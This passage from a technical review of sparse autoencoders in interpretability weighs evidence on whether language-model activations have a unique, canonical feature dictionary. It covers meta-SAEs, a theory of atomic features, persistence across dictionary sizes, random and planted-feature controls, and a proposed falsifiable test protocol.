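A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check these decompositions at scale, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, while guessing would have been right for 20%. But the other four candidates were random latents,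 so matching the general topic would often have been enough.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. If those directions were random, four well-chosen directions out of 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5%, so latents in the larger SAE share components. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing each meta-latent with the most similar latent in that SAE and retraining the meta-SAE's encoder made the meta-SAE's reconstructions only slightly worse.

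That leaves 45% of the variance unexplained. The part of the "Einstein" direction that the meta-latents don't explain could be error or could be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. In the second case, the network would have a separate Einstein feature that is active alongside broader ones, and the SAE would have merged them into one latent. The experiment supports the claim that this SAE's latents are composites, but it does not identify their parts.

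Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### A theory in which growth reveals more of one list

The opposite view is that SAEs of different sizes find different portions of one list. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from a postulate. A language model has M true features, at most K of them active on any input, and every activation is exactly their sum:

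x = Az

Here A contains the true directions and z contains their nonnegative strengths. For some constant γ > 0, A must satisfy ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This is the lower bound in the RIP at order 2K, and it makes the codes unique.

Their first theorem also assumes that the data are rich. For every set of K features, the observed strengths must not fit into finitely many subspaces of lower dimension. No finite dataset satisfies this for K ≥ 2, so it is an idealisation. Now suppose that another dictionary, with F latents and at most k active, also reconstructs everything exactly and satisfies the corresponding inequality at order 2k. Then:

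- k cannot be smaller than K.
- If F = M and k = K, the dictionary is the true one, up to order.
- If F < M, then k is at least 2K.

The last part is new. A dictionary with even one fewer latent must use at least twice as many latents at once on some inputs.

Three directions in a plane, at 0°, 60° and 120°, illustrate the exchange. If only one is active at a time, then M = 3 and K = 1. Two latents, at 0° and 120°, can also reconstruct every input because the 60° direction is their sum, but inputs along 60° then need both latents.

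Usually the cost is much higher. For almost every set of true directions, an exact dictionary with more latents than dimensions needs

k ≥ 1 + (N − 1)(M − F)/M

In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with a tenth of its latents left out needs more than 300 active at a time to produce M arbitrary directions. This bound comes from counting parameters, since with fewer active latents the smaller dictionary has too few adjustable numbers.

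#### Why a smaller dictionary needs twice the density

The activations of any K true features fill a K-dimensional subspace, which the other dictionary must cover with finitely many supports. Finitely many smaller subspaces cannot cover a larger one, so a single support must span the whole subspace, which gives k ≥ K. When the sizes are also equal, intersecting these subspaces isolates the individual directions, as in Hillar and Sommer's proof.

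For a smaller dictionary, Peng and colleagues list which latents reconstruct each true direction. Any group of up to 2K true directions is linearly independent, so the group uses at least as many latents as it has directions. Any group of up to K directions fits within one support, so the group uses at most k latents.

If k were below 2K, these two facts would imply that every group of true directions, whatever its size, uses at least as many latents as it has members. Suppose some group uses fewer, and take a smallest such group. It has more than 2K members and uses exactly one latent fewer than it has members. We can link its members into a tree so that each link corresponds to a different latent used by both members it joins. A piece of this tree with 2K links has 2K + 1 members, which split into two sides with every link running between them. The smaller side has at most K members but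 uses at least 2K latents, which exceeds the limit of k and gives a contradiction.

By Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result on matching, each true feature could then be matched to a different latent, so F would be at least M. A dictionary with F < M must therefore have k ≥ 2K.

The coloured shapes fail the theorem's richness assumption, because blue and red never occur together, so the nine-latent dictionary is not a counterexample even though it needs only one active latent. Real features also exclude one another. A word cannot begin with both "a" and "b", for instance, so the theorem does not cover a network that represents both initials as features.

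#### Dictionaries that are too small and only approximate

Real SAEs are not exact and may have too few latents. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the *recovery principle*, covers SAEs with fewer latents than true features. It assumes that k equals K, that exactly K features are active on every input, and that the SAE's average squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also assumes that no feature is active almost every time another one is, and that, whichever features are active, their strengths can take every combination of values between 0 and 1.

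Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(F) be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the F most common. The SAE recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(F)

The constant C does not depend on F or M. As F grows, T(F) shrinks, and the condition covers more features, beginning with the most common.

The proof starts with a dictionary that keeps the F most common true directions. Its error is at most K·T(F), so a nearly optimal SAE cannot do much worse. The SAE's reconstructions must therefore be accurate on most inputs that contain a sufficiently common feature.

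The harder step is to show that the SAE uses a single set of K latents for each accurately reconstructed set of K features, rather than switching between many. The inequality prevents a code from changing abruptly between nearby activations, so a latent that is strongly active at one point stays active in a small region around it. Within that region, there is a point that the latents chosen so far cannot reconstruct, so another latent must be strongly active there. Repeating this step until K latents are chosen gives a small region throughout which all K are active, and these latents span nearly the same subspace as the true features. As before, intersecting such subspaces isolates individual features.

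The guarantee is too weak to apply to real SAEs. If frequencies fall in proportion to 1/i², the number of features it covers grows only as √F. With K = 32, the proof's constant C also exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰ even when every other quantity is as favourable as possible, so the theorem covers no feature unless the others are almost never active. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs recovered a much larger share of features in simulations, and they regard the bound as loose. The theorem is better read as a reason to expect a pattern than as a prediction of how many latents will persist.

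#### Parents and children

A hierarchy breaks the rule about co-occurrence, because "dog" is active whenever "labrador" is. A third theorem covers families in which a parent feature has two children, and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If a family is common enough, the SAE has a separate latent for the parent and for each child, and each latent fires on nearly the same inputs as its feature.

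Their directions are not unique. If z₁ and z₂ are the strengths of parent and child, then for any λ ≥ 0,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

The same latents are active on the same inputs on both sides, but the child's direction differs. Under this theory, comparing decoder directions could therefore understate how closely two SAEs match on a hierarchy.

The theorem is compatible with Dorrell's conclusion that absorption lowers the loss, because the two results assume different losses. An L1 penalty falls whenever total activation falls, whereas leaving the "dog" latent off in a TopK SAE with enough room does not lower its loss.

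The result also depends on how the strengths vary. If "dog" and "labrador" always had equal strength, one latent pointing along the sum of their directions could reconstruct every labrador exactly, with the "dog" latent off. Likewise, a single "blue square" latent could reconstruct every blue square exactly if colour and shape always had equal strength, as they do in the coloured-shape example. Peng and colleagues exclude both cases by assuming that a child can be strong while its parent is weak, so how independently strengths vary in a real network is a central question for the theory.

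### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, models that turn a whole text into one vector of 3,072 and 4,096 numbers respectively. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million of these vectors, with sizes doubling from 512 to 131,072 latents. They set k to 32 for SAEs with up to 4,096 latents, 64 for those with 8,192 to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest.

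A latent counted as persistent if one-to-one matching paired it with a latent in every larger SAE at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of latents persisted for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. The table compares persistence with seed agreement for Gemini. The last column shows the results when only the smaller SAE is retrained with k = 128.

| Latents | k | Larger SAEs to match | Matched under another seed | Persistent | Persistent with k = 128 |
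|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 8 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 5 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 2 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

At 32,768 latents, changing the dictionary size reduces agreement only slightly more than changing the seed does. Most of the latents that do not persist at this size might therefore also be missing from a second run of the same size. At 512 latents, the seeds agree closely but persistence is much lower, which suggests that many latents in the smallest SAE are reproducible mixtures. The theory predicts such mixtures when F is too small, and they are further evidence that seed agreement alone does not show that latents are atomic.

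The matching rule can count latents as persistent even when they do not exist in the larger SAE. Suppose a small SAE learns the three colours and three shapes, and a larger one learns only the nine combinations. Each colour or shape has a cosine of 0.71 with three of the combinations, so all six latents could each be matched to a different combination and counted as persistent.

Comparing when latents fire is a better test. If the nine coloured shapes are equally common, the activations of "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of only 0.5. When persistence required a correlation of 0.7, 59.7% of the latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE and 66.4% in the Nemotron SAE still persisted, so mixtures of this kind cannot explain most of the persistence.

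Common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. In the SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. This result could also have other explanations, because common latents receive more training examples and agree better between seeds. Larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones and added many narrow ones, whereas the clusters found by k-means, a standard clustering method, all became smaller as their number grew. The choice of F and k partly explains this difference, because k-means assigns each text to only one cluster.

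#### Different training data

Peng and colleagues varied the data by training SAEs with 16,384 latents on the full collection and on four subsets of it. One pair of subsets put the datasets built from Wikipedia in one subset and the rest in the other, and the second pair split the same datasets at random. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. For principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

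Only two of the ten pairs of collections share no data, so shared data may explain some of the higher figures. But even the lowest figure is far above chance, and it barely changed when the researchers counted only pairs of latents in which neither had another possible partner, which rules out mixtures as the explanation.

PCA is an easy baseline to beat because a small change in the data can rotate two components that explain nearly equal variance, whatever features the network has. It would be more informative to compare against the agreement between SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds. Judging by the figures for 4,096 and 32,768 latents, two such SAEs with 16,384 latents each would probably have many latents with no match in the other.

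Peng and colleagues also compared the largest SAEs of the two embedding models by correlating activations on the same texts. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents matched at a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 matched at 0.5. The shared latents include ones for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. These matches could come from similar features in the two models or from topics that stand out in the texts.

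The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents had a strict match in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The random seed also limits these percentages, since two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens with different seeds would not match completely. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a dictionary by its reconstruction error. Low agreement between dictionaries trained on different data collections could also partly reflect rare features with too few examples.

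Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a sample and one trained on the full data converge to the same dictionary as the data grow. But they assume that every optimal SAE has the same features and that training reaches an optimum, so the theorem cannot help establish uniqueness.

#### Parent features that disappear and return

For the hierarchies, Peng and colleagues used labelled examples of word prefixes, cities and species. For each category, they chose the single latent that best detected it and tested that latent on other examples. On average, detection was best in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level, from continents to countries and from biological kingdoms to genera. The theory predicts this result, although a larger SAE also offers more latents to choose from.

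Some parent features changed in a more surprising way. The table shows how often the best Gemini latent for words starting with "a" fired on four groups of such words.

| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents now covered most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words, and their directions mixed the parent with the child. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. With room for only one latent, an SAE learns the parent with a little of each child. With somewhat more room, it learns one parent-and-child mixture for each child, and no latent covers the whole family. With enough room, it learns the parent and children separately. The median cosine between the directions of the prefix latents fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008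 at 131,072, which is nearly perpendicular.

Dictionary size is probably not the main reason parent features return. The largest SAEs also had a k of 128, and when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same k, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too small a k may be the main reason for splitting. This fits an earlier sweep in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, where absorption became more common as SAEs grew wider and their codes sparser, with average rates of up to about 0.35.

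### How far the findings conflict

The theory of atomic features predicts that small SAEs are incomplete, so evidence that they are doesn't contradict it. Leask and colleagues measured how much of a larger dictionary already exists in a smaller one, whereas Peng and colleagues measured how much of a smaller dictionary survives in larger ones. The 2,974 persistent latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE make up 73% of that SAE but could match only 2% of the largest one.

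Two groups disagree about which latents are atomic. Leask and colleagues described the latents of a large SAE as sums of a small SAE's latents. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, describing the latents of small SAEs as sums of the largest SAE's latents, which they treated as stand-ins for the true features. Both descriptions work approximately, so writing one dictionary in terms of another does not show which contains the basic parts.

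The choice of k may explain much of the disagreement. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had between 35 and 44 active latents on average, although the largest had 128 times as many latents as the smallest. Peng and colleagues attribute composites such as "Einstein" to holding k down in this way, and *Sparse but Wrong* gives independent evidence that too small a k mixes features. One could test this by retraining the 49,152-latent SAE with several times as many active latents. If the composites arose because too few latents were active, a meta-SAE of the same size should explain much less of the new decoder than of the original.

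However, raising k does not fully solve the problem. Retraining the 32,768-latent SAE with the same k as the two larger SAEs lowered persistence for Gemini and raised it only from 38.9% to 41.5% for Nemotron.

The networks also differ. An embedding model's output summarises a whole text and is used to compare texts, whereas a residual stream has a separate activation for every token and carries information that later layers still have to process. Most of the evidence of instability comes from language models' internal activations, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Features learned from embeddings still seem to depend on the seed, though. The 54.5% agreement for Gemini at 32,768 latents is not far above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia-160M with the same number of latents, and their matching rule was stricter because it also compared encoder weights.

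Evidence from other networks is mixed. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes on a model trained on molecules. In early layers, more than 80% of the smaller SAE's latents had a counterpart in the larger one with a cosine above 0.9, but elsewhere the share fell to between 55% and 65%. These figures are somewhat inflated because several latents could share a counterpart. In GPT-2's residual stream, Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that reappear across seeds are much more likely to have a close match in an SAE for the next layer. The reproducible latents therefore seem to reflect something that persists beyond one layer, but this comparison did not vary dictionary size.

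Partial persistence is compatible with both positions. The theory of atomic features does not predict what share of latents should persist, because its constant is too large to use and the true frequencies are unknown. A share of 70% therefore does not confirm the theory, just as 30% would not have refuted it. Persistence also does not refute Leask and colleagues, who deny only that any one size yields the whole list of features. A sharper test would follow the latents that do not persist. If they are mixtures of a fixed set of features, those features should appear as separate latents in larger SAEs and remain at all sizes above that, provided k is large enough. If the parts keep splitting, the original latents were not mixtures of this kind.

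## What would count as evidence that a canonical feature basis exists?

The claim that a network has one canonical set of features combines four claims: the network's activations follow a sparse model, one dictionary fits that model better than any other, SAE training finds this dictionary, and the network's later layers compute with the quantities that the SAE's latents measure. Each of these can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

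| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations follow a sparse model | With moderate k and F, an SAE reconstructs new activations far better than Gaussian vectors with the same covariance | Activations are no easier to reconstruct than those vectors |
| The best dictionary is unique | The runs with the lowest loss share one dictionary, even across designs | Two dictionaries with equally low loss have different directions |
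| Training finds it | The same procedure recovers planted features from comparable synthetic data | Restarting a run from another run's solution lowers its loss |
| The network computes with it | Changing one latent has a more selective effect on later layers than changing a mixture of latents | Mixtures have equally selective effects |

The comparison with Gaussian vectors is necessary because a wide enough dictionary can reconstruct anything. Leask and colleagues' other two requirements, completeness and atomicity, fit the same scheme. An incomplete dictionary leaves part of the activation unexplained, which weakens the sparse model. Whether a latent is atomic depends on the later layers, which determine whether "blue square" is one variable or two.

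### When two runs disagree

Suppose two seeds produce different dictionaries, A and B. Both may fit the data equally well, or one run may have stopped at a poor solution. If B has a clearly lower loss, A was not the best dictionary, and the disagreement is not evidence about whether the best one is unique. A researcher can confirm this by restarting the first run from B with the same data order and settings. If training stays near B and the loss stays lower, the first run had failed to reach a better solution. If A and B have equal losses, and training stays near each one when restarted from it under the other's settings, the loss has at least two solutions, and fitting the data cannot single out either.

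In Wang and colleagues' synthetic experiment, with 100 true directions in 80 dimensions, ordinary TopK runs learned different dictionaries because the optimiser missed a better solution. Their mean squared error was 0.026, while a variant that learns its latents in a fixed order reached 0.007 on the same data with the same F and k. The differences between the ordinary runs are therefore not evidence against a unique dictionary.

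On a language model, the average loss is too coarse for this comparison. An unstable latent in GPT-2 fires on about 0.18% of tokens. If a run without that latent had a squared error 10% higher on those tokens, its average loss would rise by only 0.018%, and the two runs would look tied. A fair comparison uses only the inputs on which the unmatched latents fire.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because a shared bias can also produce it.

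### Agreement by construction

PCA returns the same directions on every run, up to sign, when no two components explain the same variance, but those directions need not be features. Suppose two features have directions 60° apart and are active independently, with equal frequency and strength. PCA then returns the direction halfway between them and the direction perpendicular to that, neither of which is a feature. The halfway direction has a cosine of 0.87 with both features, so it would pass the usual 0.7 threshold as a match for either one.

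PCA's solution is unique because of its constraints. A linear autoencoder without a sparsity limit finds the subspace of greatest variance, but any set of directions that spans the subspace reconstructs the data equally well. Wang and colleagues build on *nested dropout*, which cuts the code off after a random number of units during training, so that the first few units must reconstruct the data as well as possible on their own. If the directions must also be perpendicular, the only solution left is the PCA directions in order of variance. These constraints select one of the equally good solutions without changing the data.

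Ordered SAEs apply nested dropout to sparse codes. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that, if the data come from nonnegative sparse codes and a dictionary that meets the spark condition, every minimum of the nested loss is the true dictionary with its features sorted by how often they occur. Most of that conclusion follows from the assumed spark condition. The nested loss is supposed to add only the order, which the Hungarian algorithm can recover afterwards.

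The theorem also fails when features occur together. Suppose there are three perpendicular features and two are active at a time. When the nested loss reconstructs with only the first latent, tilting that latent slightly towards the second feature lowers the error, for the same reason that latents mix features when k is too small. The true dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the combined loss. The proof assumes that any minimum of the combined loss also minimises the full reconstruction error, which is false in this example.

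In the synthetic experiment, ordering brought the SAEs much closer to the true dictionary, but agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds rose only from 0.57 to 0.66. Someone who measured only that agreement would have missed most of the improvement.

The gains on language models were mixed. Wang and colleagues compared ordered SAEs with *Matryoshka SAEs*, in which only a few nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the activation. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the earliest latents of the ordered SAEs agreed better across seeds. This advantage disappeared once the comparison included somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 latents, and over the whole dictionary the Matryoshka SAEs agreed better. Results on Pythia-70M followed a similar pattern for two text collections.

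*Archetypal SAE* (2025) constrains each decoder direction to be a weighted average of actual activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The paper compares five dictionary-learning methods on four vision models, at five levels of sparsity. Small changes to the dataset could change an ordinary SAE's dictionary considerably. Older methods were more stable but reconstructed activations less accurately. The constraint reduced the instability, and it can be added to existing SAE designs such as TopK.

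The archetypal constraint can also exclude the true features. In the coloured-shape example with no bias, every activation contains one colour and one shape in equal amounts, so every average of activations contains as much colour as shape. An archetypal dictionary therefore could not contain the pure "blue" direction, however consistently it found "blue square". Centring the activations first would remove this obstacle, but a constraint still helps only if the true features satisfy it.

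Constrained methods still provide useful evidence when compared with unconstrained ones. If a constraint improves agreement between runs and leaves the loss unchanged, the original loss probably had several equally good solutions, and the constraint selected one. If the loss falls, as in the synthetic experiment, the earlier runs had converged to worse solutions. The most convincing evidence would be archetypal, ordered and TopK SAEs all learning the same directions, because no single constraint could then explain the agreement.

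### Networks that have learned nothing

An SAE trained on a network with random weights cannot find learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on three randomized versions of the models: one from before the first training step, one with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, and one that kept only its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input).

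They then scored a language model's explanations of 100 latents from each SAE. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the test does not give high scores to everything. In the smallest models, the random networks scored relatively low, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish trained from random one-layer models.

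One likely reason is that text is already sparse. If a layer's inputs are x = Dz with a sparse code z, multiplying them by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same code but a different dictionary. A random layer can therefore pass on sparse structure already in its inputs, and it may also add some. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian vectors and sparse mixtures through a small random network. SAEs needed many more active latents for the Gaussian inputs than for the sparse ones, but the two sets of outputs were almost equally easy to reconstruct.

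A good sparse fit is therefore weak evidence that training has given the network a set of features. The table's comparison with Gaussian vectors is a first step, but the random network is the stronger control.

Some measurements do distinguish trained networks from random ones. In the trained models, latents in deeper layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, while most latents in the random models still fired on only one or a few. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their explanations well. Agreement between seeds also distinguishes the networks, since almost no latents were stable across seeds in Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2.

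### Autoencoders that have learned little

The opposite control keeps the trained network and restricts the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs with the decoder directions frozen at random values and others with the encoder weights frozen at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

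The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well a simple classifier detects a labelled concept from the best one or five latents. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
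|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Explanations of the soft-frozen latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline matches it on all of them. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons don't establish equality, because each SAE had only three seeds.

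The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. Training can turn a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature far enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that no latent has a realistic chance of reaching 0.8 with a given feature, but the decoder's success at editing may still come from the part of each direction that it learned. The fully frozen decoder is the cleaner control, and it was clearly worse at editing.

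High scores for probing and explanations cannot show that a dictionary is unique. Two frozen decoders initialized with different seeds have unrelated directions by design, yet each would score nearly as well as a trained SAE on single-latent probing.

Agreement across seeds passes this control. Two soft-frozen latents that start from unrelated random directions and turn as far as they can towards the same feature each reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Their cosine with each other is then only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Latents that reappear across seeds with a cosine of 0.7 must have moved much further from their starting points. This argument requires different starting points, since two runs with a shared initialisation could agree simply because neither had moved far.

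### Planted features as a positive control

Running a method on a random network tests whether it finds features that are not there. A second control, using data with planted features, tests whether the method can recover features known to be present. Without this second control, a failure to find a canonical basis could be due to either the network or the method.

Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. Random directions satisfy the spark condition with probability 1 for codes this sparse. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent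 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

With more realistic frequencies, where a few features are common and most are rare, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. So training can miss most of the true dictionary even when the sparse model holds and the dictionary has unique codes. A negative result on a language model would be informative only for features common enough for the method to find.

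These features were active independently of one another. *SynthSAEBench-16k* is a harder test with 16,384 features. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 hierarchies, in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is. Korznikov and colleagues again found that TopK came closest to the true directions on it, with an average best cosine of 0.64 at k = 20, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three.

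Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the same planted features to check the standard quality scores. One score measures how well removing latents corrects a classifier that relies on a misleading cue. When the test removed many latents, this score was negatively correlated with recovery of the planted features. On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 latents removed, this score and a related one for changing a single concept both fell as training went on, so by these scores an untrained SAE would look better than a trained one.

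Many scores are also noisy. Chanin trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each and computed 34 measures. Only seven separated the variants reliably, and four of those just measured reconstruction. On several others, the best variant was different for each seed. The most reliable quality score was a probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of five. A test for a canonical basis should therefore measure agreement and downstream effects directly instead of relying on a general quality score.

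### A test that could fail

Peng and colleagues derived predictions about dictionary size, training data and hierarchies from their theory before testing them. Their persistence results came from a single design and included no random network or intervention. The following protocol adds both. It tests the claim that the common features in layer 7 of GPT-2 are canonical and that SAEs recover them. The thresholds are judgement calls, so researchers should publish them before training anything.

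1. **List the candidates.** Train a reference TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and list every latent that fires on at least 0.5% of tokens.
2. **Fix the prediction.** At least 80% of the listed latents will have a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs. A match requires a decoder cosine of 0.9 and an activation correlation of 0.9 on new text, which rules out pairs such as "blue" and "blue square".
3. **Vary everything that should not matter.** Train SAEs with five seeds, three sizes, two text collections and three designs, such as TopK, JumpReLU and archetypal. That makes 90 SAEs, slightly fewer than Gerasimov and colleagues trained. Choose k for each by a rule set in advance. One text collection should separate properties that usually occur together.
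4. **Run both controls.** Repeat the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, where fewer than 10% of listed latents should persist. Repeat it on synthetic data with planted features of similar frequencies, where it should recover at least 90% of the common ones.
5. **Investigate the failures.** When an SAE lacks a listed latent, insert that latent in place of the nearest one and resume training. Then compare the loss on the inputs where the latent fires.
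6. **Check the computation.** Take pairs of persistent latents that often fire together. Remove each latent's contribution and count how many of the 3,072 neurons in the next feedforward block account for 90% of the change. Then do the same, with changes of the same size, for the two directions halfway between the latents, (d₁ + d₂) and (d₁ − d₂), rescaled to unit length.

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, 52% of latents were stable under a more lenient rule, with a single size, design and dataset. Common latents reappear more often than rare ones, so the predicted 80% is possible but far from certain.

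The restarts in step 5 make failures easier to interpret. If the inserted latent stays and the loss falls, the original training run missed it, so the failure is evidence of an optimisation problem. If the latent stays and the loss does not change, the data allow both dictionaries, which is evidence against uniqueness. If training moves the latent away and lowers the loss, the listed direction was not optimal under those conditions, so that direction depends on the experimenter's choices.

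The neuron count in step 6 is meant to distinguish the latents from other directions in the same plane. If some neurons respond to d₁ and others to d₂, changing a mixture affects both groups, so mixtures should affect more neurons than the latents do. If they don't, the count provides no evidence that the next block processes the latents as separate variables. This check assumes that each feature affects relatively few neurons. If both the latents and the mixtures affect most of the block, the result is inconclusive.

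How the directions are chosen before the intervention matters. In the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, a trained mask selects which latents to change. With tens of thousands of latents available, the mask can combine directions that mean little individually into a useful edit, which may be why even random decoder directions scored 0.55. Similarly, Zhang and Wang note that meeting all their criteria for a good dictionary, such as completeness and the absence of duplicates, does not establish causal use, which also depends on whether later layers use the latents in a given context.

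The claim would be refuted if the planted features passed, fewer than half of the listed latents persisted, and most restarts ended in a tie. It would also fail, as a claim about the network, if the mixtures were consistently as selective as the latents. If the planted features did not pass, the experiment would be uninformative. If the random GPT-2 had as many persistent latents as the trained one, the agreement would come from the text or the method.

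A refutation would apply only to single directions at this layer. The network could still have canonical subspaces, which a similar protocol could test for by comparing groups of latents. A success would cover only common features and could not separate properties that occur together in both text collections.

### Whether the question has to be settled first

Researchers can use SAEs for steering and similar tasks without knowing whether a canonical feature basis exists, because they can test the results directly. Greater consistency would not necessarily improve those results, since the more consistent of Nelson and colleagues' modified SAEs did no better on practical tests.

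The random baselines support this view because a frozen random decoder, which is as far from canonical as a dictionary can be, still reaches 0.69 on probing. But they also weaken it. If random directions do nearly as well as learned ones, a good probing score is no reason to believe that the SAE has discovered anything about the network. Anyone who defends SAEs as useful therefore has to show that they beat simpler methods on the task itself.

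Nelson and colleagues reply that identifiability is a minimum requirement. This is right for claims about what a model contains, such as a report that it has no latent for deception. But the requirement applies to the conclusion, which can be identifiable even if the whole dictionary is not. A researcher can repeat an analysis with ten SAEs that differ in seed, size and design, and keep only the findings that hold in all of them. A finding about a subspace could pass this test even if no single latent in the subspace does.

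Such repetition doesn't replace the other controls. Ten SAEs can share a bias, and a method can easily be identifiable without being correct, as with PCA. If a safety claim rests on the absence of a feature, the ten SAEs would also have to recover planted features about as rare as that one. Current SAEs would usually fail this test, given the recovery rates that Korznikov and colleagues measured for rare features.
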